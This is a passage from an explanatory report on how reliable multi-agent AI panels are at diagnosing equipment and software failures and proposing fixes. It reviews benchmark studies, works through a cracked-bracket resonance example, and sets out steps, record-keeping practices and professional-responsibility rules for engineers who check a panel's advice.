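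Warning the reasoning agent about these mistakes in its prompt made no meaningful difference, but letting the agents exchange their full code and output as well as summaries cut communication errors by up to 15 percentage points. The bracket panel made a similar error when the coordinator's summary left out the frequent starts.

Scores are much higher on the easier task of naming a faulty service, which is one of the small programs that make up a larger one. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested nine agent systems on 500 faults deliberately introduced into a program for booking train tickets. On the same Qwen model, the systems named a faulty service in 42.6 to 79.6 per cent of cases, and one reached 90.0 per cent on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

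The five systems built specially for diagnosis all did worse than the four general-purpose ones, and mABC, a multi-agent design, came last. Lu and colleagues say it scored low because it doesn't go back for more evidence as the investigation develops, so the result is evidence against that design more than against panels in general.

### Right causes with wrong explanations

How accurate AI diagnoses appear depends heavily on what counts as correct. In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 500 failures, having traced how each fault spread from its source to the visible symptom. On average, the models named at least one correct source in 76.0 per cent of cases, but the exact set of sources in only 20.7 per cent.

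The models named a correct source and gave a verified path from it to the symptom in 61.5 per cent of cases. About a fifth of the answers with a correct source did not explain how it caused the failure. Without the right explanation, a panel may propose the wrong mitigation. For example, if it correctly identifies the pump as the source of the cracked bracket but wrongly attributes the damage to the pump's heat, it may recommend a heat shield.

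Lu and colleagues found the same weakness. Even when an agent system named the right service, its account of how the fault spread had an average F1 score of at most 0.67 out of 1. *DataTrace* (2026) cites a study called AgentLens that found a similar problem in software repair. Depending on the model, 0.5 to 23.2 per cent of the repairs that passed their tests came from a chaotic or unverified process.

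Wrong answers also differ in how much harm they do. The best models found the cause in only 25 per cent of the 1,079 expert-validated incidents in Traversal's *ORCA-Bench*, and they proposed an implausible cause in up to 40 per cent. An engineer who doesn't know the subject may act on an implausible cause that an expert could quickly reject.

### Industrial equipment and real failures

Patel and colleagues' *AssetOpsBench*, the maintenance benchmark with chillers and air-handling units, is closer to physical engineering. It began with more than 140 human-written questions and has grown to 467 scenarios, according to *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026). Agents tend to fail when they have to count across documents, combine several sources or work out how pieces of equipment are related. The scores cover a wide range of maintenance tasks,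 so a good score doesn't show that a system can diagnose a fault.

*Fault Cause Identification across Manufacturing Lines* (2025) tests diagnosis more directly. Its system ranks possible causes of faults on a real assembly line for car pressure sensors, and the researchers measure its precision and recall. However, the test covers only three fault scenarios, and the system is a model trained on failure records, not a panel.

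*Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with a team of agents on real failures. The researchers worked with Westermo, a maker of network equipment that tests its devices every night. Both systems ran on GPT-5.4 with the same data and tools. In the team, a coordinator divided the work among four agents that retrieved test information, identified the devices, analysed the logs and wrote the report.

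Six practitioners rated the single agent's and the team's reports on two failures for correctness, reasoning, clarity, usefulness, trust and how realistic the proposed fix was. The single agent had the higher median rating on every question for one failure, and the team had the higher ratings for the other. The practitioners saw no systematic difference between the reports. The team took about 130 seconds per report, compared with about 40 for the single agent, and cost roughly twice as much.

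These ratings measure how correct a report seemed to its readers, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with a confirmed cause. A realistic fix may also fail when someone applies it. One practitioner noted that if the agent's output describes something as normal, the reader might not think to check it.

### Failure tables and hazard studies

When a language model drafts a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), completeness matters more than in diagnosis, because a failure left out of the table may go unprevented. Lynch, Lorenzi and colleagues (2024) report in *FMEA Builder* that language models could correctly generate over half of an FMEA's key content. That could save an engineer a lot of typing, but someone still has to supply or correct the rest. The models used in the study are also old by now.

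*Chat-of-Thought* (2025) describes a panel for the same job, in which agents with different roles discuss and refine the table. The paper reports that specialists confirmed the system reliably identifies failure modes, causes and effects, but its results section gives no scores. Readers can't tell whether the discussion produced a better table than a single model would have.

For *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams asked ChatGPT 3.5 in November 2023 to analyse six consumer products, including fire extinguishers and window blinds, and had product-safety professionals judge the results. The model was better at brainstorming failure modes and mitigations than at the other tasks. Some of its results contained errors, and the professionals found its guidance too generic and occasionally outlandish.

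In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four single models the same piping diagram and compared their hazard and operability study (HAZOP) worksheets with one prepared by experts. All four models scored above 86 per cent for similarity, but only 19 to 37 per cent of their scenarios were valid. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, averaging 34 per worksheet, of which between 7 and 13 would be valid at those rates.

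The two results are compatible because nearly identical sentences can have opposite meanings, such as "the load is static" and "the load is not static".

The models' safeguards were also mostly procedural, such as inspecting something more often. Collier and colleagues describe the usual order of preference in product safety, which is to design the hazard out, then add guards, and rely on warnings and training only if neither is possible. A worksheet full of procedures can therefore look thorough while offering mainly the weakest kind of protection. Lee and colleagues measured how varied the safeguards were, but not whether they would work.

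In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) had experts on a portable water system review a model's analysis for coverage, accuracy and usefulness, which at least separates completeness from correctness.

Two other studies used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding unsafe control actions, such as a car braking too late. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) concluded that ChatGPT may be too unreliable to carry out STPA without human help. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) found weaknesses in the analyses of both ChatGPT and Gemini. Like the HAZOP studies, these tested single models, so they don't show what a panel would add.

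### Testing a change in simulation

The system in *LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models* (Xia, Weyrich and colleagues, August 2026) tests a change before recommending it. The researchers built it with the drug company AstraZeneca to improve crystallisation, the step in which a drug comes out of solution as solid crystals. The user describes the current process and a goal, such as a median crystal size of 50 micrometres.

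Five of the six agents run on GPT-4o, and the sixth is ordinary software. One agent turns the request into a list of requirements, and another plans which experiments to run. An operator agent writes the code for each experiment, and the software agent runs it on AstraZeneca's simulation model. The remaining two interpret the resulting graphs and write the report.

Each experiment changes one setting and keeps the others fixed. If f is the simulation and x₁ to xₙ are the settings, the system compares

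f(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) with f(x₁ + δ, x₂, …, xₙ)

Any difference in the simulated result must come from the change δ. For the bracket, the same method would change the thickness from 4 to 5 mm, keep the box and the material the same, and recalculate the natural frequency. However, changing one setting at a time can miss combinations. A thicker plate and a softer mounting might work well together even if neither helps alone.

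In one example, the simulation reversed the advice. Without it, GPT-4o suggested cooling at 3 °C per hour instead of 5.25 to get larger crystals. In the simulation, the faster rate gave larger crystals, so the full system recommended cooling even faster than 5.25 °C per hour. As a rule of thumb, slow cooling favours large crystals. The simulation may be right about this process, but an engineer would want to check such a surprising result in the plant. The comparison also covered only the two rates, neither as fast as the one the system recommended.

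Two senior specialists rated the system's work on five tasks, using a scale of 1 to 5. They judged how well the results and reasoning fitted their own experience and how useful the output would be in production.

| Version | Correctness | Usefulness | Predictions that the simulation confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.1 | 4.2 | 76% |
| Without the requirements agent | 3.4 | 3.8 | 45% |
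| Without simulation | below 3 | below 3 | – |
| GPT-4o alone | below 3 | below 3 | – |

The team without the simulation scored "below 3", as did GPT-4o alone, so dividing the work among agents was not enough to make the answers usable. The requirements agent did help once the simulation was available. But the study did not include a lone agent with access to the simulation, so it is unclear whether the team was necessary. The specialists also read the full reasoning, so they could probably tell which versions had used the simulation.

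A prediction counts as confirmed if the simulated result moved towards the goal as the agents expected. This tests the agents' understanding of the simulation, and is evidence about the real process only if the simulation is accurate. The full system carried out only 64 per cent of the simulation runs that users considered necessary. Xia and colleagues describe the system as an aid to the user's judgement and report no trial in a plant.

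### Which of the four qualities the studies measured

In the table, "measured" means that the researchers compared the output with a reference answer, and "opinion" means that people rated it.

| Study | System | Cause right | List complete | Mitigation works | New hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, *OpenRCA* | Two agents | Measured | Partly | No | No |
| Fang and colleagues | 11 models | Measured | Measured | No | No |
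| Lu and colleagues | Single agents and teams | Measured | Partly | No | No |
| Jansson and colleagues | Single agent and team | Opinion | No | Opinion | No |
| Lee and colleagues | Single models | Measured | Partly | No | No |
| Xia and colleagues | Team with simulation | Opinion | No | In simulation | No |

None of the six measured whether a mitigation created a new hazard. Software benchmarks test only whether a system finds the cause, and the crystallisation specialists were not asked about side effects. A simulation can reveal some side effects, such as a wider spread of crystal sizes, but only if the model includes them and someone checks for them.

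### Weaknesses in the evidence

**Incomplete reference answers.** *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review, cites a study in which ChatGPT identified failure modes that human analysts had missed. A test that uses the analysts' table as its answer key would count these as mistakes. Suppose the analysts list 20 failure modes, and the system finds 16 of them and adds four more. Measured against the analysts' list, its precision is 80 per cent. If three of the additions are real failure modes that the analysts missed, its true precision is 95 per cent.

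**Language models as judges.** *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 16 kinds of reasoning failure in other models' diagnoses. Models tend to share errors, so the judge may accept a plausible mistake made by the model it is judging. The researchers who reran *OpenRCA* also used a model to label errors, but they limited it to yes-or-no questions and verified every classification themselves. Xia and colleagues rejected automatic judges because a language model has no experience of the particular process.

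**Artificial faults.** A researcher who introduces a fault knows the cause for certain, but such faults may be too easy to find. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) examined popular public benchmarks and found that in most cases the faulty service also had the most prominent symptom. A program that always picked the most prominent symptom would therefore often be right. In the bracket case, it would pick the bracket. *OpenRCA* uses real failures, but it gives the system a 30-minute window in which to look, as *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) explains, and an engineer investigating a crack that grew over several months would have no such hint.

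**Answers in the training data.** The *OpenRCA* cases have been public since January 2025, so newer models may have learned from them. This could account for part of the rise from 11 to 35 per cent, although models have also become much more capable. In the study of the pressure-sensor line, the test scenarios and their answers were kept out of the system's training, which is easier with a company's private records.

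Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, warn against ranking methods by one score combined across different systems. In the *OpenRCA* rerun, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall result, but on the 51 telecom failures it got 6 right and GPT-5 mini got 8. That difference could be chance, but a firm should still care most about the score on equipment like its own.

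**Suppliers' own tests.** *Causely* (2026), a study named after the product it tests, reports that adding the product raised an agent's accuracy in root-cause diagnosis from 75 to 100 per cent. The published percentages would fit 12 cases per category. If so, there were no errors in 12 cases, and the rule of three puts the highest plausible error rate at about 25 per cent. Traversal sells AI for diagnosing software failures, so it benefits if general models do badly on its benchmark. Both results may be right, but they and Siemens's test of its circuit-board agents need repeating by someone with no commercial interest in the outcome.

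### The missing trial

None of these studies checks whether the failure comes back after a panel's mitigations are in use. A company, or a group of companies, with many similar machines could test this in a trial. The trial would randomly assign each new fault to an engineer working as usual, an engineer with a single agent, or an engineer with a panel. The agent and the panel would have the same documents, tools and computing budget. Because the machines are real, a qualified engineer would have to approve every change before anyone made it.

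After a year, inspectors who don't know which group a machine was in would record whether the same failure had returned and whether the change had caused a new one. For a sample of cases, they would also confirm the original cause by measurement. Running the panel alongside the engineers without showing them its advice would test its diagnoses cheaply and safely, but it wouldn't show whether the mitigations work, because nobody would install them.

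The trial would have to be fairly large. If 20 per cent of repairs normally fail within a year and a panel would halve that to 10 per cent, the trial would need about 200 faults in each of its three groups, or 600 in total. That would give it an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. New hazards would be even harder to rule out. If 200 changes introduced none, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.5 per cent.

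## How should an engineer check a mitigation that a panel proposes?

No published study has checked whether a panel's mitigations stop failures from coming back, so an engineer has to test each proposal before relying on it. For the cracked bracket, the engineer would test whether a 5 mm plate outlasts the 4 mm one.

### How much checking a proposal needs

An engineer should put more effort into checking a mitigation when a wrong answer could do more harm and when the decision depends more on the panel. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) uses the same two factors to set how strictly a project should follow its rules for simulations. Its matrix combines the consequence of a bad decision with the simulation's influence, meaning how much of the evidence comes from the simulation. NASA did not write the matrix for AI panels, but it works just as well with a panel's report in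 place of the simulation.

| Influence on the decision | Negligible harm | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling (no other evidence) | Light | Judgement | Full | Full | Full |
| Significant | Light | Judgement | Judgement | Full | Full |
| Moderate | Light | Judgement | Judgement | Judgement | Full |
| Minor | Light | Light | Light | Judgement | Judgement |
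| Negligible | Light | Light | Light | Light | Judgement |

"Full" means the case should meet the whole standard. "Judgement" means the project's managers and technical authority decide, and "light" means there is no pressing need.

Suppose that, at worst, another crack would make the box fall and cause a minor injury, which NASA classes as moderate harm. If the engineer has only the panel's report, the case belongs in the "full" group. Once the engineer has some test results from the real bracket on the real skid, the panel's influence drops to minor and the case moves to "light". If the box could severely injure someone, the case would also start in "full", but the same tests would only move it down to "judgement".

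The engineer should decide how serious the harm could be, because a panel that has missed a hazard will also underrate it. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) applies a similar principle to medical devices. Its *VVUQ Standards Portfolio* (2026) explains that the evidence for a model should match how heavily people rely on it and the consequences of a wrong decision.

### Ten steps

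1. Restate the problem from the original data. Go back to the fault report, photographs, drawings and measurements, and describe the failure without using the panel's summary. The summary may lack the fact that matters, as the coordinator's brief lacked the frequent starts.

2. Compare the roster with the disciplines involved. List everything that acts on the part, such as weight, motion, heat, chemicals and electricity, and find out which agent dealt with each. A firm that has tested the panel's selection on closed cases will know which disciplines it tends to miss. A bracket on a pump skid moves, and none of the three agents examined motion.

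3. Turn the advice into testable claims. "Fit a 5 mm bracket" rests on at least four: fatigue caused the crack, the weight of the box supplied the stress, a thicker plate will lower that stress, and nothing else will get worse. The structures agent calculated only the third.

4. Trace every number and standard to its source, and open the source. Some wrong inputs stop the software, but others pass unnoticed. In the aerospace case that Pradas-Gómez and colleagues studied, a new set of loads differed from the previous one in four ways. A new file format and new names for parts of the model would have broken an ordinary script. Imperial units in place of metric ones, and an instruction to multiply certain forces by 1.04, would have caused silent errors. The agent handled all four correctly in ten runs out of ten, though ten successes only show, with 95 per cent confidence, a success rate of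 at least 74 per cent.

5. Seek evidence against the claimed cause. Most of what the engineer can see will fit several explanations, so look for something that would separate them. If an identical pump runs continuously and its bracket has cracked after a similar number of hours, frequent starts are probably not the main cause. The panel's own diagnosis of fatigue already counts against a static load.

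6. Make an independent check, by a route that does not depend on the agents. A second panel on similar models is a poor substitute, since its agreement may add only a fraction of an effective vote. For the bracket, a vibration calculation takes a few minutes on a pocket calculator.

7. Look for new failure modes. This is the one of the four qualities of a mitigation that the published tests neglect most. For each property that the change alters, ask what depended on the old value. A thicker plate changes the stiffness and weight of the bracket, the length of bolt it needs and the clearance around it.

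8. Set a pass criterion before testing. Write down what to measure, under which conditions, and which result would mean rejection. Someone who has already ordered 20 brackets will find it easy to accept a borderline result.

9. Test the change under the conditions that broke the old part, and test the old design in the same way for comparison.

10. Monitor the change in service. A bracket can pass a one-day test and still crack after six months. If the old one lasted five months, the first inspections should come well before that.

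For a cheap, reversible change that can't hurt anyone, the first seven steps may take half an hour, and trying the change may be enough of a test. If a failure could injure someone, a second engineer should do the independent check and look for new failure modes.

### What the thicker plate does to the vibration

The bracket's natural frequency is the rate at which it swings after a knock. If the pump shakes it at nearly the same rate, each push adds to the swing. This is called resonance. The 4 mm bracket with its box has an assumed natural frequency of 36 hertz (Hz), or 36 swings per second. The pump runs at 2,950 revolutions per minute, which is 49.2 Hz.

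The calculation treats the bracket as one mass on a spring. The plate is the spring, and its mass can be ignored because the box is so much heavier. The calculation also assumes that the skid shakes equally hard before and after the change.

Stiffness is proportional to the cube of the thickness, so the 5 mm plate is (5/4)³ = 1.95 times as stiff. Natural frequency is proportional to the square root of stiffness divided by mass, so it rises by a factor of √1.95 = 1.40, from 36 to about 50 Hz, which is almost exactly the pump's running speed.

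The next formula gives the amplification, the factor by which resonance multiplies the load that the shaking puts on the plate:

amplification = 1 / √((1 − r²)² + (2ζr)²)

Here r is the pump's frequency divided by the bracket's natural frequency, and ζ (zeta) is the damping, which measures how quickly the swinging dies away. The example assumes 2 per cent damping (ζ = 0.02).

| | 4 mm plate | 5 mm plate |
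|---|---|---|
| Static stress, relative to the 4 mm plate | 1 | 0.64 |
| Stiffness, relative to the 4 mm plate | 1 | 1.95 |
| Natural frequency | 36 Hz | 50.3 Hz |
| r | 1.37 | 0.98 |
| Amplification | 1.15 | 17 |
| Vibration stress at running speed, relative to the 4 mm plate | 1 | about 9 |

The amplification rises almost fifteenfold. A given load produces only 64 per cent as much stress in the thicker plate, so the vibration stress rises about ninefold. The structures agent's figure for the static stress was correct, but it did not include the vibration stress.

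How much this matters depends on how hard the skid shakes. If its peak acceleration is a tenth of gravity, vibration adds about 12 per cent to the static stress in the old bracket. In the new bracket, the vibration stress alone slightly exceeds the old static stress, and the peak total is about 54 per cent higher than in the old bracket. The stress goes through more than four million cycles a day. Aluminium has no clear stress below which it survives any number of cycles, so the new bracket might fail sooner than the old one.

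The ninefold figure is sensitive to the assumed frequency of 36 Hz. If the true frequency is 10 per cent lower, the vibration stress rises by a factor of about 4.5, and if it is 10 per cent higher, by a factor of about 1.6. The stress rises in all three cases, but the engineer needs a measurement to know by how much.

The calculation also suggests a cause that the panel never considered. The pump passes through 36 Hz on its way to and from 49.2 Hz, so the old bracket briefly resonates at every start and stop. That would explain why a frequently started pump breaks its bracket. On the same assumptions, a 6 mm plate would have a natural frequency of 66 Hz, which the running speed never reaches. Its static stress would be 56 per cent lower than the original bracket's, and its vibration stress at running speed about 14 per cent lower. However, pumps also shake at multiples of their running speed,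 and the workshop has only confirmed that it can make 5 mm brackets, so the 6 mm plate needs checking too.

A tap test would show whether the simple model fits. With the pump stopped, the engineer attaches a light accelerometer to the box, taps the box with a soft hammer and records the ringing. The number of swings per second is the natural frequency. The damping is calculated from how fast the swings shrink. At 2 per cent damping, each swing is about 12 per cent smaller than the one before. The 4 mm bracket must be new, because a crack makes the plate less stiff.

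A 5 mm prototype should then ring at 1.4 times the frequency of the 4 mm bracket. If it rings at only 43 Hz, for instance, the bolts or the skid are probably flexing, and a thicker plate adds less stiffness than the formula predicts. The tap test doesn't measure how hard the pump shakes the skid, so the engineer needs a second accelerometer on the skid, recording during steady running and several starts.

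### Verification and validation

A panel with a structural solver could have simulated all this, but a simulation needs two separate checks. ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a teaching module, defines verification as comparing the numerical solution with the exact solution of the mathematical model, which shows whether the software solved the equations correctly. It defines validation as comparing the result with experimental measurements, which shows whether the equations were the right ones. The module adds a third task, uncertainty quantification, which means estimating the total uncertainty in the result. The official definitions are in ASME's *Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification Terminology in Computational Modeling and Simulation*, whose current edition dates from 2022 and whose next is due in 2027.

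To verify a simulation of the bracket, the engineer could halve the size of the mesh elements and see whether the predicted natural frequency changes. To validate it, the engineer would compare that frequency with the one measured in the tap test. Verification should come first, because the errors from a coarse mesh and a wrong assumption can cancel out and produce a match by luck.

NASA grades a model's validation from 0 (insufficient evidence) to 4. A model reaches level 2 if its main results agree with data from a sufficiently similar system, such as a bracket on another pump. Level 3 requires agreement with data from the real system in a representative environment, and level 4 requires agreement over the real system's full range of operation in its real environment. For the bracket, that range includes starts and stops as well as steady running.

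In *The hidden friction in AI-assisted Engineering*, Rouleau and Ghidella had an AI agent plan and build a thermal model of an average car's disk brakes. The agent first wrote a plan with its assumptions, equations, parameters and tests, which the engineers refined over several rounds. Rouleau and Ghidella argue that without such a plan, an agent can produce a model that runs but does not reflect what the engineers intended.

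A plan makes the assumptions visible, but in this case the model and its tests came from the same plan. If the plan was based on a steady flow of cooling air, the model could pass every test and still be wrong for a car that brakes hard and then waits at a traffic light. A stronger check would use something outside the plan, such as conservation of energy. A 1,500 kg car loses about 580 kilojoules when it stops from 100 km/h, and the heat in the model should equal that amount minus the losses to drag and rolling resistance. Checking that the model gives the right disc temperature would still require a measurement on a real brake. Rouleau and Ghidella, who work for MathWorks and used its toolkit, report neither such a measurement nor an example of a model that ran but was wrong.

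### Testing the bracket

A sensible first criterion is that the natural frequency must be at least 20 per cent away from the running speed, so below 39 Hz or above 59 Hz. The 5 mm plate fails this, so the engineer can reject it before anyone cuts metal. The old bracket, at 36 Hz, passes but still cracked, so the engineer also needs a second criterion for start-ups.

Before testing a mitigation, an engineer should set a pass criterion, such as a limit on the stress near the support, measured with a strain gauge over ten starts and an hour of steady running. A qualified engineer would take the limit from fatigue data for the alloy and the number of cycles expected in service. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues similarly require each test case for their agent to specify in advance what counts as a correct result and who or what will judge it.

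The engineer should first test a new 4 mm bracket, with a steel cable to hold the box in case the bracket breaks. If the stress in the bracket is low during both starts and steady running, something else probably caused the crack, and a thicker plate may not help.

### Why reviewers accept wrong advice

Most of these steps depend on someone willing to disagree with the panel. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of resulting error, following wrong advice and missing problems that the system did not mention. An engineer who orders the 5 mm bracket without thinking about vibration makes both errors.

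*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI predictions affected the judgement of 28 trained pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI prediction beside each image. The predictions improved their estimates overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases a wrong prediction led an expert to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

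The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. A panel's software should therefore make it as easy to reject a proposal as to accept it. For example, a form that asks for a written reason only when the engineer disagrees will discourage disagreement.

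Longer explanations may not help. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and reoffending with help from an AI model, and adding analyses written by a language model did not significantly change their accuracy or how much they relied on the AI. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. An engineer can quickly check a natural frequency shown with its formula and inputs, which is much easier than checking twenty pages of minutes from the panel's discussion.

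None of these experiments involved engineers reviewing a panel, so the 7 per cent figure does not show how often engineers would accept a bad bracket. A survey of software engineers, *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors Associated with Large Language Model* (2026), is slightly more relevant. Most respondents opposed using AI-written code without review, but many asked a model before consulting documentation or colleagues. Even if they check the model's answer carefully, it may still determine where they look first.

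Pradas-Gómez and colleagues warn that agents may take over the small, satisfying problems and leave engineers with an exhausting supervisory role, as some software engineers already report, but they did not measure this. In their trial with two engineers, one delegated the whole task and checked it at the end, while the other inspected each step. Both got the same correct result, but the second engineer also learned how the task worked, which would help in spotting an error next time.

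### Forming a view before reading the panel's

Engineers can write down their own diagnosis before they read the panel's. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for doing this in safety analysis. An engineer who starts from an AI's list of hazards tends to think in the list's categories and to spend time checking it instead of looking for hazards it missed. Siddique estimates that checking takes 60 to 70 per cent of the effort. Engineers also doubt hazards they found themselves if the AI did not list them, and managers who see an analysis produced in minutes allow less time for the work.

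A calculation with invented figures shows what is at stake. Suppose an engineer alone would find 70 per cent of the hazards and a panel 50 per cent, and that their misses are independent. If they work separately and merge their lists, together they find

1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 85 per cent

Now suppose the engineer reads the panel's list first and, as a result, finds only 40 per cent of the hazards that the panel missed. The total is

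0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70 per cent

That is no better than the engineer working alone, though the combined list may look more thorough because both the engineer and the panel contributed to it.

Siddique's argument is theoretical, and no measurement supports the estimate of 60 to 70 per cent. The experimental support comes from other fields. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which asking people to decide before they saw an AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance. *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that people tend to like such measures less, even when they work, so a firm shouldn't judge them by user satisfaction. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study of 77 people working with a language model that had false information planted in its answers. Those who relied on it least had taken care to understand the task, while the heaviest users often skipped that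 stage. Careful people may be more likely both to study the task and to rely less on the model, so this doesn't prove that understanding the task first protects anyone.

An engineer who makes a diagnosis before reading the panel's report may still be misled by it. In the pathology experiment, all the experts had made their own estimates beforehand, and wrong advice still overturned some correct ones. But two weeks had passed, and the experts may not have remembered their first answers. An engineer with a written diagnosis to compare with the panel's report is in a better position.

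The written diagnosis also lets a firm measure how far the panel moves its engineers. Rosbach and colleagues describe a standard measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (panel's estimate − first estimate)

If an engineer first estimates the peak load on the bracket at 200 newtons, the panel's estimate is 100, and the engineer settles on 110, the engineer has moved 90% of the way to the panel's estimate, so the weight given to its advice is 0.9. A firm should worry if the weight is just as high in cases where the panel later proved wrong.

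Writing a first diagnosis before reading the panel's report takes only ten minutes, so this evidence is enough to justify it. The exercise works best for an engineer who knows the subject. An engineer who doesn't know about resonance may write "fatigue, use a thicker plate", read the same words in the panel's report, and take the match as confirmation.

### Who answers for the decision

Professional bodies hold the engineer responsible, however much of the work the AI did. The legal term in the United States is responsible charge. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) defines it as active involvement in the engineering from conception to completion, with the engineer making the decisions or directing the people who make them. Reviewing a finished document does not meet this definition, so an engineer who types in a fault report, reads the panel's final page and signs it would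 probably not be in responsible charge.

NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* applies the definition to an environmental engineer who used AI tools to write a report and to draft plans for groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checked the report thoroughly but gave the plans only a cursory review, and the client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. NSPE's ethics board did not object to using AI for the plans, but found that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge. The board holds that AI-generated work needs at least as much scrutiny as work by a person. It also criticised the engineer for uploading the client's data without permission, a risk that also applies to anyone who gives a panel confidential drawings.

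Under the rules that the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors set out in *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), a licensed engineer must control all the data that goes into an AI program and be able to reproduce its output without AI. Licensees also should not use AI on a project where they lack competence established through education and experience.

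This last rule conflicts with the main attraction of a panel, which is help in disciplines the engineer doesn't know. Under the rule, a vibration engineer could use a panel to save time on the bracket, but a maintenance engineer couldn't use one in place of a vibration engineer. That seems right for a part whose failure could hurt someone. A panel can still help the maintenance engineer see that the problem involves vibration and prepare good questions for a specialist. An hour of the specialist's time may cost less than the second bracket.

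The guidelines apply only to people licensed in North Carolina, and a maintenance engineer in a factory may have no licence. In that case, the firm should name someone with the relevant competence to approve the change. NSPE argues in *Position Statement No. 03-1774* (2023) that people who design, develop or oversee AI with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. This is the society's policy rather than law, and for now the person who signs for the bracket can't pass the responsibility to the panel's supplier.

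### What to record

The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors expects licensees to keep records of data inputs, processing methods, assessments of the AI tools and validation procedures. For a panel's proposal, a useful file would contain:

- the original fault report and the engineer's own diagnosis, dated before the panel's answer
- the exact request, the versions of the model and software, and the full output, including any objections
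- the roster, and any disciplines that the engineer added
- each claim, with the source of every number and the edition of every standard
- the independent calculation and its assumptions
- the pass criterion, dated before the test, and the raw measurements
- the name of the person who approved the change, and the reasons
- the inspection dates and what the inspector found.

The model's version matters because the same request may produce different advice after an update. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues also store the agent's scripts with their inputs and outputs so that another engineer can rerun them.

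The engineer may also want to tell the client that AI was used. NSPE's ethics board found no general duty to disclose this unless the contract requires it, but recommends considering disclosure when AI played a significant part in the work.

Half a page is enough for a trivial change. The inspection results are the easiest part to neglect because they arrive months after everyone has moved on to other work, but only they can show whether the new bracket lasted longer than the old one.
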